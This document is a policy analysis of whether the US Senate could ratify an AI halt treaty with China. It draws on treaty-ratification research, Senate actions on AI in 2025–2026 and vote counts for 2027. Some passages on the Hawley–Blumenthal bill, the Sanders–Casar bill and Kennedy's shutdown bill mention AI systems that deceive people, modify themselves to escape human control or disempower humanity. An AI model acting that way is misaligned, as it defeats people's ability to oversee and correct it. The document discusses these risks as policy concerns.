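Estimated support ranged from about 57% in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80% in Hawaii and Connecticut. Senators from more supportive states were more likely to vote yes. But once Jeong controlled for senators' ideology, state opinion had no detectable effect, and the same was true among Republicans alone. He concludes that opinion works indirectly, because voters elect senators who broadly share their views and then leave the details to them.

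Jeong estimated each state's opinion of the treaty using its Republican share of the presidential vote, so his estimates partly measure how Republican the state is. That makes him more likely to find a link between state opinion and senators' ideology. He also studied only two treaties and had less polling on the test ban.

He also estimates that a majority in every state favoured New START, which means all 26 senators who voted no went against their state's estimated majority. They probably had little to fear from voters, because in a Pew survey that December, cited by Kreps and colleagues, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. When William Roth of Delaware voted against the test ban while facing re-election, Joseph Biden joked, "Bingo! That's $200,000 worth of ads." The evidence from these two treaties suggests that Biden overestimated how much voters would care.

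### Why Democratic presidents pay more

Republican presidents seem to get arms treaties approved more easily. Kreps and colleagues list the main arms agreements with Moscow since 1945, along with several wider treaties. At least 88% of the Republican senators who voted supported each one signed by a Republican president. Five signed by Democrats reached a vote. The three from the 1960s won between 76% and 100% of Republican votes, but the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty won 7% and New START about a third.

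The table wrongly shows 90% of Democrats supporting New START, when all of them did, and puts the START I vote in 1994 instead of 1992. More importantly, it omits the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a Republican administration signed and only 53% of Republican senators supported. With that treaty included, a Republican president's signature looks like a less reliable predictor of Republican senators' support. The pattern for Democratic presidents since the 1960s is based on two votes.

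Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a model from game theory. Each politician in it prefers a level of military spending that depends on how much he values strength abroad compared with spending at home. His satisfaction is

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that his country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is higher for more hawkish politicians. The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the rival.

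Suppose the rival spends 10% and the United States spends 15%. A politician with g = 0.9 would like to spend 20%, while one with g = 0.4 would prefer 10% even if the rival cut nothing. If the second politician becomes president and signs an arms treaty, he might have signed it even if he expected the rival to cheat. The pivotal senator knows less about the rival than the president does, so he has reason to doubt a dove who says the cuts are safe. A hawk's signature is more reassuring, since he would not accept the cuts unless he trusted the rival to make its own.

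A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who has the expertise to judge the treaty. If the treaty cuts more than that senator wants, the president can offer concessions in return for his endorsement, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Other senators can still learn something from the endorsement even if they know about the concessions, because an expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. This only works if the other senators can see what the president conceded.

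Kreps and colleagues call the extra cost the "ratification premium" and test the idea on two pairs of treaties. When Nixon sought approval of SALT I in 1972, he promised money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, among other things. He gave up little, since Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. For SALT II, Carter had to look for an endorser and settled on Sam Nunn after Jackson and Baker turned him down. In August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases in defence spending of at least 4% to 5% a year, when Carter had requested 3%. Carter resisted at first, then announced an increase of about 4% on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

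They conclude that Carter came close to success, and cite Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. That is possible but hard to check, and by Rowny's count of about 55 supporters, Carter was well short of the two-thirds he needed.

The second pair is George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia, which the Senate approved unanimously, and New START. Their terms were similar, but New START had better verification. Bush had to offer senators little more than reassurance, whereas Obama offered his plan to modernise the weapons complex in return for support. His officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010 before they turned to Corker for an endorsement. This is the closest comparison available, but Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia gave senators another reason to be suspicious in 2010.

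The model predicts that polarisation will raise the premium for Democratic presidents and tempt them to use executive agreements instead of treaties. A Republican president who signed a halt treaty would have an easier time winning Senate approval, especially if he had previously opposed limits on AI, because critics would find it hard to accuse him of wanting the limits regardless of what China did.

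Two of the model's features fit an AI halt badly. Kreps and colleagues assume that the other country will accept extra American military spending, and Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered. China might object if the increases went to military uses of AI that the treaty still allowed. Kreps and colleagues also note that few interest groups pay attention to arms control, so a president can bargain with one or two senators. Trade agreements create winners and losers at home, so a president has to offer concessions to more people. A halt treaty would probably be more like a trade agreement, since it would impose heavy losses on AI companies and their investors.

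### The cost of Senate time

Kelley and Pevehouse asked why treaties stall even when they seem to have enough support. Using data starting in 1967, they tracked whether and when 352 multilateral treaties signed by the United States were submitted to the Senate and approved. They used survival analysis, which estimates how different conditions lengthen or shorten a wait and can include pending treaties.

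They argue that presidents and senators have limited time and would often rather spend it on domestic laws. One unexpected result supports this argument. Presidents whose party held more seats in Congress took longer to submit treaties, perhaps because they had a better chance of passing domestic laws. In a typical year, presidents submitted about 20% of the treaties awaiting submission when their party lacked a majority, and 16% when it had one. This small gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simple comparison, but it also appears in the fuller analysis.

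Once a treaty reached the Senate, approval took about 40% longer if carrying it out required a further law, as a halt treaty would. Approval also took nearly 40% longer when the committee chairman was noticeably more conservative. It was slower outside presidential election years too. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years. Arms control treaties took about as long as environmental ones, and human rights treaties took much longer.

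Kelley and Pevehouse also give some of these effects in years, such as six extra years for a treaty that needs a further law. Those figures are for a human rights treaty, the slowest kind, so they are too high for most treaties, and the percentages are a better guide.

The large number of treaties makes these results more reliable than studies of two or four votes, but most of the treaties were routine, and the data exclude bilateral agreements such as SALT II, INF and New START. The results therefore don't show that 2028 would be a better year than 2027 for a halt treaty. An election year is a quiet time in the Senate for a treaty that few voters have heard of, but it can be the worst time for a famous one, as SALT II showed.

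In 2009, Richard Lugar said that leaders of both parties had been reluctant to use cloture on treaties because the debate would take time from matters with more domestic appeal. A halt treaty would be important enough to get floor time if it had the votes, so competition for floor time would be more of an obstacle for smaller AI agreements that preceded it.

### Treaties that never reach a vote

Researchers who study only recorded votes see a biased sample, because presidents and Senate leaders hold back treaties they expect to lose. For example, a president might negotiate 20 treaties, ten of which could win two-thirds of the Senate. If he brings those ten to a vote, plus two he has misjudged, the Senate approves ten of 12, or 83%, even though only half of the 20 could have passed.

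Studying only famous defeats causes the opposite error. Someone who looked only at SALT II, the test ban and the Law of the Sea might conclude that the Senate rejects every ambitious treaty, so the treaties it approved between 1988 and 1997 are an important comparison.

Recorded votes leave out many treaties, according to data from Kelley and Pevehouse. Of the 352 treaties that the United States signed, presidents submitted 320 to the Senate and never submitted the other 32. The country ratified about three-quarters of the 352, so roughly 60 treaties reached the Senate but were not ratified, although some were recent and may have moved forward since. Even treaties that a president names as priorities can stall. *The United States and Multilateral Treaties* reports that in 2009 Obama's administration told the Senate it wanted to join a convention on discrimination against women, but neither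 that convention nor the Law of the Sea Convention came to the floor in the years that followed.

Presidents can also avoid the Senate. Peake, Krutz and Hughes found in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (2012) that in his first three years, Obama made executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but used treaties far less. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* reports that the number of multilateral treaties the United States joined had already fallen from a record 105 in the 1990s to 62 in the 2000s. If presidents increasingly send the Senate only the treaties they are sure it will approve, its approval rate could stay high even as senators become more hostile.

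Selection also affects the terms of treaties. A president who knows the pivotal senator will reject deep cuts negotiates shallower ones. The arms treaties that passed may therefore show which limits presidents thought senators would accept, and they are weaker evidence of how senators would treat an agreement as demanding as a halt treaty.

Kelley and Pevehouse tried to correct for part of this bias by estimating how likely each treaty was to reach the Senate. The correction did not change their results on approval, but it could only cover treaties that a president had signed. Nobody has a list of the agreements that governments never negotiated because they expected the Senate to refuse.

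A majority leader would probably schedule a vote on a halt treaty only after counting close to 67 supporters, so a treaty that reached a vote would be likely to pass. Its chance of approval at signing would be much lower. Past roll calls are a fair guide to the chance of approval once a vote is scheduled, but a much weaker guide to the chance at signing, which China would have to judge before it made concessions.

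## The Senate on AI limits with China, 2025–2026

By early December 2026 the Senate had not voted on any agreement with China to limit AI. Senators had voted on state AI rules, sponsored bills on chip exports and domestic safety, and written to President Trump about his talks with Xi Jinping. The senators who publicly asked for an agreement were nearly all Democrats or their allies. Republicans who wanted limits mostly wanted them on AI at home or on what China could buy.

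### State rules and chip sales, 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from that summer's budget bill. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, had promoted the ban, arguing that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell of Washington State, the committee's senior Democrat, led the effort to remove it. Cruz voted with the majority once he had clearly lost, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban. More than a year later, Cantwell's staff listed the ban's removal among her achievements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

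Many Republicans opposed the ban because it would have overridden laws their own states had passed, so the 99 votes against it don't show that 99 senators want to limit AI. But the industry had badly wanted the ban, and the administration had supported it. Its defeat suggests that Republican senators will vote against AI companies when something else matters more to them.

In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to test advanced models in a federal programme. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would have to assess systems that could match or exceed human thinking in most fields, or change themselves to escape human control. The bill also calls for plans to monitor computing hardware and cloud services, and a halt treaty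 would need such monitoring too. The Senate has not debated the bill.

Senators spent more of 2025 on chip exports. In August Trump decided to let AMD and Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a fee. Mark Warner, Chuck Schumer and four other senior Democrats asked him to reverse the decision, arguing that the sales "run counter to U.S. national security interests" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025)). In October, Schumer, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and ten other Democrats wrote to Trump just before he met Xi in South Korea. According to Senate Democrats' summary of the letter, they told him that AI chips should never be a bargaining chip.

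The following month Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed a resolution in favour of keeping the most advanced chips out of China. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, joined them. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* quotes Coons saying that American prosperity and safety "rests on our ability to win the AI race". Cotton wanted to protect "American AI dominance from adversaries like Communist China".

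The sponsors' main evidence was that China had invested more than $200 billion since 2014 and still struggled to make advanced AI chips, so it had to smuggle them or buy them legally. A halt treaty would contradict the sponsors' aim because the United States would stop racing, but their evidence would help the treaty's supporters. If China makes few advanced chips of its own, inspectors would have fewer to find, although smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace.

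Chip companies resisted these measures. The Senate's defence bill for 2026 would have required them to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling to countries such as China. A Nvidia spokesperson said the provision was meant to solve "a problem that does not exist". Congress left it out of the final law.

### Chips, data centres and China, March to August 2026

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate on 25 March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without their own AI safety laws. That would put pressure on China without a treaty, but it would require China to adopt protections that the United States did not yet have.

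On 30 April, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a bill to tighten oversight of chip exports, which went to the Banking Committee (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). The Republicans were Jim Banks of Indiana, Cotton, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and the Democrats were Cortez Masto, Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren (BillTrack50).

Coons and Ricketts then led a resolution on the wider threat from China shortly before Trump's May summit with Xi in Beijing. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2026) named 16 backers, nine of them Republicans. NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit* quoted Coons warning Trump not to "give away the store in negotiations in exchange for fig leaves", and reported that some Republicans had criticised Trump for allowing powerful AI chips to go to China. The resolution's sponsors would probably also ask what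 the United States had given up for an AI agreement.

By August some Democrats were also complaining about the administration's handling of new models at home. Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. Warner and four colleagues asked how officials judged whether a model threatened national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

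### Sanders's treaty and bill

On 3 September Sanders announced that he would seek a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He wanted the ban to apply "at home and around the world", according to his Senate office's announcement.

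Ten days later he explicitly called for a treaty. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he said Trump "must negotiate a comprehensive treaty with President Xi" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He compared it to the INF Treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. The comparison is a little too favorable to his proposal, because the INF Treaty covered weapons that both countries had already built and could count.

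Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, published their bill on 23 September, and Sanders introduced it that day as S. 5493. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The House bill would pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Developers could not train or modify such systems, or release unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had written its safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

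The bill's definition of superintelligence would probably cause trouble in committee. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity. Most definitions of superintelligence require more than matching human abilities, and an AI no better than a competent office worker at many different jobs might meet this one.

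The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Opponents could argue that models already on sale can do at least one of these things. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* noted that regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities had gone too far. Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting computation, which inspectors can measure.

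S. 5493 is a domestic bill, but it would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. That objection is one of the better arguments for a treaty.

### Kennedy's emergency button

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a much narrower law. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a way to shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy worried that AI able to improve itself might escape human control, and said he wanted to balance innovation and public safety.

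On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements on it. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

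Because the Senate held no vote, the episode does not show how many Republicans agreed with Paul. His objection, that a rule about dangerous systems would also catch useful ones, would probably come up again in a treaty debate. Supporters could answer that the treaty leaves existing uses alone, but Paul might still ask who would decide which future medical systems counted as specialised.

### Seventeen Democrats and a mutual pause

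On 23 September, the day before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 other Democratic senators wrote to Trump, asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced models. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development to help prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and other harms.

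The 17 senators made verification central to their request and cited the arms agreements with the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals could check each other's compliance. They also wanted people to keep control of autonomous weapons and Congress to keep strengthening American safeguards without waiting for China. They considered both countries' existing rules inadequate and were unsure how consistently China applied its own.

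In their letter, the senators asked Trump only to consider a pause, which falls well short of a halt treaty, and they wrote of protecting American "safety and leadership in AI". A senator could sign it and still vote against a treaty that gave up the American lead. Even so, the signatories are the nearest thing to a list of Senate supporters for an agreement.

Four of the 17 signatories, Van Hollen, Cantwell, Warren and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, hold seats that run until at least January 2029. Another, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, was up for re-election in November. Democratic senators Dick Durbin, Gary Peters, Jeanne Shaheen and Tina Smith did not run again in 2026. Even if all four of the retiring senators signed, most of the 17 would still be in the Senate in 2027.

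The 17 signers were a little over a third of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus. Some of the others may have agreed without signing, but the caucus clearly has two aims for China, limiting its access to chips and reaching an agreement with it. At about the same time, Schumer, the Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Warren and Luján had supported both aims. The two are compatible in principle, since a country can withhold chips while it negotiates, but Chinese officials might ask for the chips as part of any deal.

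### What Republican senators have backed

No Republican senator appears to have endorsed an agreement with China to limit AI development. The measures Republicans did support would apply to American companies or restrict what they sell abroad.

| Date | Measure | What it would limit | Republican senators behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Removal of the ban on state AI rules | Nothing directly; states stayed free to regulate | 52 of 53 |
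| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Release of untested models in the United States | Hawley |
| November 2025 | Coons–Cotton resolution | Chip sales to China | Cotton, McCormick |
| April 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip exports to rival countries | Banks, Cotton, Ricketts |
| September 2026 | AI Emergency Button Act | Sale of advanced models that nobody can shut down | Kennedy |
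| September 2026 | Van Hollen letter | Development in both countries, by agreement | None |

Hawley and Kennedy accept that advanced AI might escape human control, which is the main premise of a halt treaty. They have not said that China would keep a promise to stop. Cotton and Ricketts care a great deal about China's AI, but they want the United States to stay ahead of it. Their endorsement would be very valuable to a president, for the reason Kreps and colleagues give about hawks, and would probably take the most concessions to win.

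Todd Young of Indiana may be easier to approach. He sponsored the 2025 resolution supporting the Law of the Sea Convention and backed the May 2026 resolution on threats from China. This suggests he does not see international agreements as concessions to Beijing, although neither resolution dealt with AI limits.

### Trump's position, up to Shenzhen

Trump has mostly described AI as a race that the United States is winning. On 13 September, the day Sanders called for a treaty, Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing new models, though it includes measures for national security risks.

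Chinese officials did not welcome the American warnings either. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in mid-September that "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony". Chang Jun Yan, a military specialist in Singapore, told the BBC that an AI deal between the two governments was "next to impossible" because each saw the technology as part of its core national security.

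Later that month, the two governments did agree to set up a new line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the new term caught on, a treaty banning superintelligence would be harder to explain, because Trump's use of the word includes the AI people already use.

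Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not defined it. That account gives little detail, and the United States had not published its own version when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

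Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest American description the next day, saying the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gave a fuller wording, that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Chinese state media described a broader aim. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always remained under human control.

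Xi and Joe Biden had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither statement limits how powerful an AI system a country may build or provides a way to check compliance, and the Senate has nothing to approve. Xi's phrase about human control could support stricter rules later if he meant it to cover companies' research as well as armies.

That same week, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese ministries opposed the rules, and Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Such a scandal makes senators more suspicious of China and more interested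 in inspections, so it could help or hurt a treaty's chances.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Trump has changed his mind about chip sales to China more than once and has spoken warmly of his relationship with Xi, so his opposition to AI limits may not be permanent. But only the president can negotiate a treaty, and senators who want one can do little except press him to pursue it.

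### Money, laboratories and campaigners

Some in the AI industry were funding political groups before there was any treaty to oppose. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that started with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These donors were fighting over domestic rules, but the same organisations could start lobbying senators as soon as a treaty appeared. The groups that fought SALT II and the test ban needed months or years to build that capacity.

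The leaders of the two best-known laboratories have since moved towards limits. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and that others in the industry immediately attacked the idea. Amodei also said Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, then wait 14 days before using a new model in research on its successors.

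The same day, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold, under shared standards that did not penalise more careful companies.

A senator could quote either proposal to support a treaty, although neither was for a halt. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety methods improved, while Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei had told CBS News in September that the hardest part of slowing down was what to do if China did not honour the slowdown. A verified agreement would address that worry better than slowing American companies alone. These executives might therefore testify for a treaty that allowed later increases and against a permanent ban.

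Other companies were moving in the opposite direction. On 1 December Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download and modify. Amazon could not recall such a model once people had copied it, so a halt treaty would have to accept any models already released this way.

Campaigners for an agreement also disagreed about how far to go. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had argued in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. When Sanders and Casar published their bill, he gave them credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Someone like Steinhauser may be better than Sanders at persuading Republican senators, though he asks for less.

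### What the polls asked

Several polls from 2026 suggest that Americans are worried about AI. In a Politico poll, about two in three said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and that nearly half of Americans strongly opposed it (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Sanders also cited a finding that 81% thought Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI, which Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reported without naming the pollster.

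None of these figures measures support for a treaty with China. Someone who sees a moderate risk from AI might still want the United States to build it first. Opposition to a nearby data centre is even weaker evidence, because it may be about noise or electricity bills. Nobody in these polls had to weigh the drawbacks of a halt or decide whether to trust China. SALT II and the test ban were both popular when pollsters asked about them in general terms, but that support did not produce enough Senate votes to approve them.

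Sanders said that in November's local ballot measures, voters in 46 of 47 communities chose to stop or limit new data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, said that about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed, and that voters mostly cared about bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Either count would get a senator's attention, and these votes may matter more than a poll because people had to turn out to cast them. But a senator could respond by supporting limits on data centres and opposing the treaty.

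### Plans for January

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", though only the president can formally declare one. Sanders's bill had not moved since September, but Democrats won both chambers in November and he plans to reintroduce it in January (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He is also due to return as chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings. Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals (Curi, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*).

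A treaty would instead go to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose members include Van Hollen and Duckworth. Shaheen, its senior Democrat, is retiring, and Coons is next in seniority, so he may well become chairman. Coons has said that American safety depends on winning the AI race, and as chairman he would decide whether to hold hearings on a treaty to stop it. If a president could win his support, his record on chips would make it unusually persuasive to Republicans.

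If Sanders's bill passed both houses, Trump would probably veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. With every member voting, that is 67 senators, the same number a treaty would need, and 290 House members. China would have promised nothing in return.

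## Counting to 67 for an AI halt in the Senate that meets in January 2027

The Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 midterms and will hold 56, counting two independents, against 44 for the Republicans, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). KSL (2026) called this their largest majority in 16 years, but it is 11 short of the 67 votes a halt treaty needs. The Democrats last held more seats in December 2010, when 58 Democrats and 13 Republicans approved New START.

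If all 56 non-Republican senators voted for a halt treaty, it would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or 25%, to reach 67 votes. Obama won 31% of Republican senators for New START, and Clinton won 7% for the test ban.

### Past Republican votes applied to 44 seats

The table below takes the share of all sitting Republican senators who voted for each earlier treaty and applies it to 44 seats. It then shows the totals if three, five or ten Democrats vote no. The Senate never voted on the Law of the Sea Convention, so its row uses the 13 Republicans who had not promised by July 2012 to oppose it. That row is an upper limit, because some of the 13 would surely have voted no.

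| Precedent | Republicans in favour | Votes from 44 Republicans | Total with all 56 Democrats | 3 Democrats vote no | 5 vote no | 10 vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1999 | 4 of 54 (7%) | 3 | 59 | 56 | 54 | 49 |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | 8 of 47 (17%) | 7 | 63 | 60 | 58 | 53 |
| Law of the Sea, 2012 (ceiling) | 13 of 47 (28%) | 12 | 68 | 65 | 63 | 58 |
| New START, 2010 | 13 of 42 (31%) | 14 | 70 | 67 | 65 | 60 |
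| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 18 | 74 | 71 | 69 | 64 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 29 of 55 (53%) | 23 | 79 | 76 | 74 | 69 |

If every Democrat voted yes, four of the six shares would be enough to reach 67. If three Democrats voted no, the New START share would give exactly 67. If ten voted no, only the Chemical Weapons Convention's share would be enough.

These totals illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. Each share comes from one vote, or one count of pledges, on one treaty, and senators' views of one treaty are a weak guide to their views of another. Chuck Grassley of Iowa voted against the test ban, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). He voted for the Kigali Amendment 23 years later. He and Mike Crapo of Idaho will be the only Republicans in the new Senate who voted on the test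 ban. Because Susan Collins lost her seat in November, Lisa Murkowski will be the only Republican left who voted for New START.

The Republican membership has also changed since the Kigali vote. The Congressional Record printed the roll call after a statement by Capito (2022), *Treaty Document No. 117-1*. Of the 21 Republicans who voted yes, only eight will serve in the new Senate: John Boozman, Shelley Moore Capito, Grassley, John Kennedy, Jerry Moran, Murkowski, Roger Wicker and Todd Young. Sixteen of the 27 who voted no will still be there, as will the two who were absent. The other 18 Republicans will have arrived since the vote, including whoever replaces Marsha Blackburn. She has won the governorship of Tennessee and plans to appoint her own successor, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth not being considered for Blackburn's Tennessee Senate seat, AP source says*.

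Much of that loss happened in the seats that Democrats have just won. Altimari and Lesniewski (2026), in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, list the nine: Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Republicans who voted for Kigali held six of them in 2022. Those six seats are now among the 56, so applying the full 42% to the remaining Republicans counts some of the same support twice. Of the 24 Republicans who voted on Kigali in 2022 and are still in the Senate, eight voted yes. If a third of the 44 also voted yes, the Kigali row would fall from 18 Republicans to 15 and the total from 74 to 71.

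Kigali was also an unusually easy treaty for a Republican to support. NRDC's *Senate Ratifies Amendment to Global Treaty Phasing-Down Super-pollutant HFCs* described a coalition ranging from the environmental group NRDC to the US Chamber of Commerce. Some Republicans had asked Trump to send the amendment to the Senate during his first term, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022), but he never did. Nobody has found a similar group of Republicans asking for an AI halt. Presidents and Senate leaders usually keep treaties off the floor when they expect to lose, so most of the rows describe treaties that somebody thought could pass.

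### Who the eleven Republicans might be

A president looking for 11 Republicans could begin with the eight who voted for Kigali. They include Kennedy, who has proposed a law requiring a way to shut down advanced AI models, and Young, who has supported the Law of the Sea Convention. Josh Hawley voted against Kigali, but his bill on testing advanced AI shows that he takes the danger seriously. Even if all nine voted for the treaty, which is optimistic, the president would still need two more. They would have to come from the newer senators or from Republicans like Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, who have mainly tried to keep China behind the United States.

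Of the eight Kigali supporters, all but Capito and Wicker hold seats that are up in November 2028. Unless they retired, those six would vote on a halt treaty in 2027 or 2028 with a Republican primary approaching. Two Republican senators, Bill Cassidy and John Cornyn, lost their primaries in 2026. Treaties probably had little to do with these losses, since Cassidy had voted for Kigali and sponsored a resolution supporting the Law of the Sea Convention, while Cornyn had voted against Kigali. Still, Republicans running in 2028 have recently seen primary voters unseat sitting senators.

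The party is also losing senators whose judgement on foreign policy colleagues might have trusted. The National's *Who's in and who's out of US foreign policy circles* (2026) lists Collins, Thom Tillis and Mitch McConnell among them, along with Lindsey Graham, who died in July. All four voted for Kigali. Leslie Shedd of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called it a "significant hollowing out" of Republican expertise. Most senators cannot judge a complicated treaty for themselves, so they need a colleague they trust to do it. Carter turned to Sam Nunn and Obama to Bob Corker, but it's hard to say who could play that part for a halt treaty. Cotton might be the most persuasive, but he would also be among the hardest to win over.

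### How many Democrats would vote yes

Democrats have voted for arms treaties almost unanimously since 1988, but those treaties did Democratic senators very little political harm at home. Starting the count at 56 votes may therefore be less safe than that record suggests.

SALT II is a better warning. Carter had 59 senators on his side, but Henry Jackson opposed the treaty and eight other Democrats were still undecided in December 1979. Those nine were 15% of his side. Losing the same proportion of 56, eight or nine senators, would raise the number of Republicans needed from 11 to 19 or 20, about 45% of the party. Of the treaties in the table, only the Chemical Weapons Convention won a larger share of Republicans.

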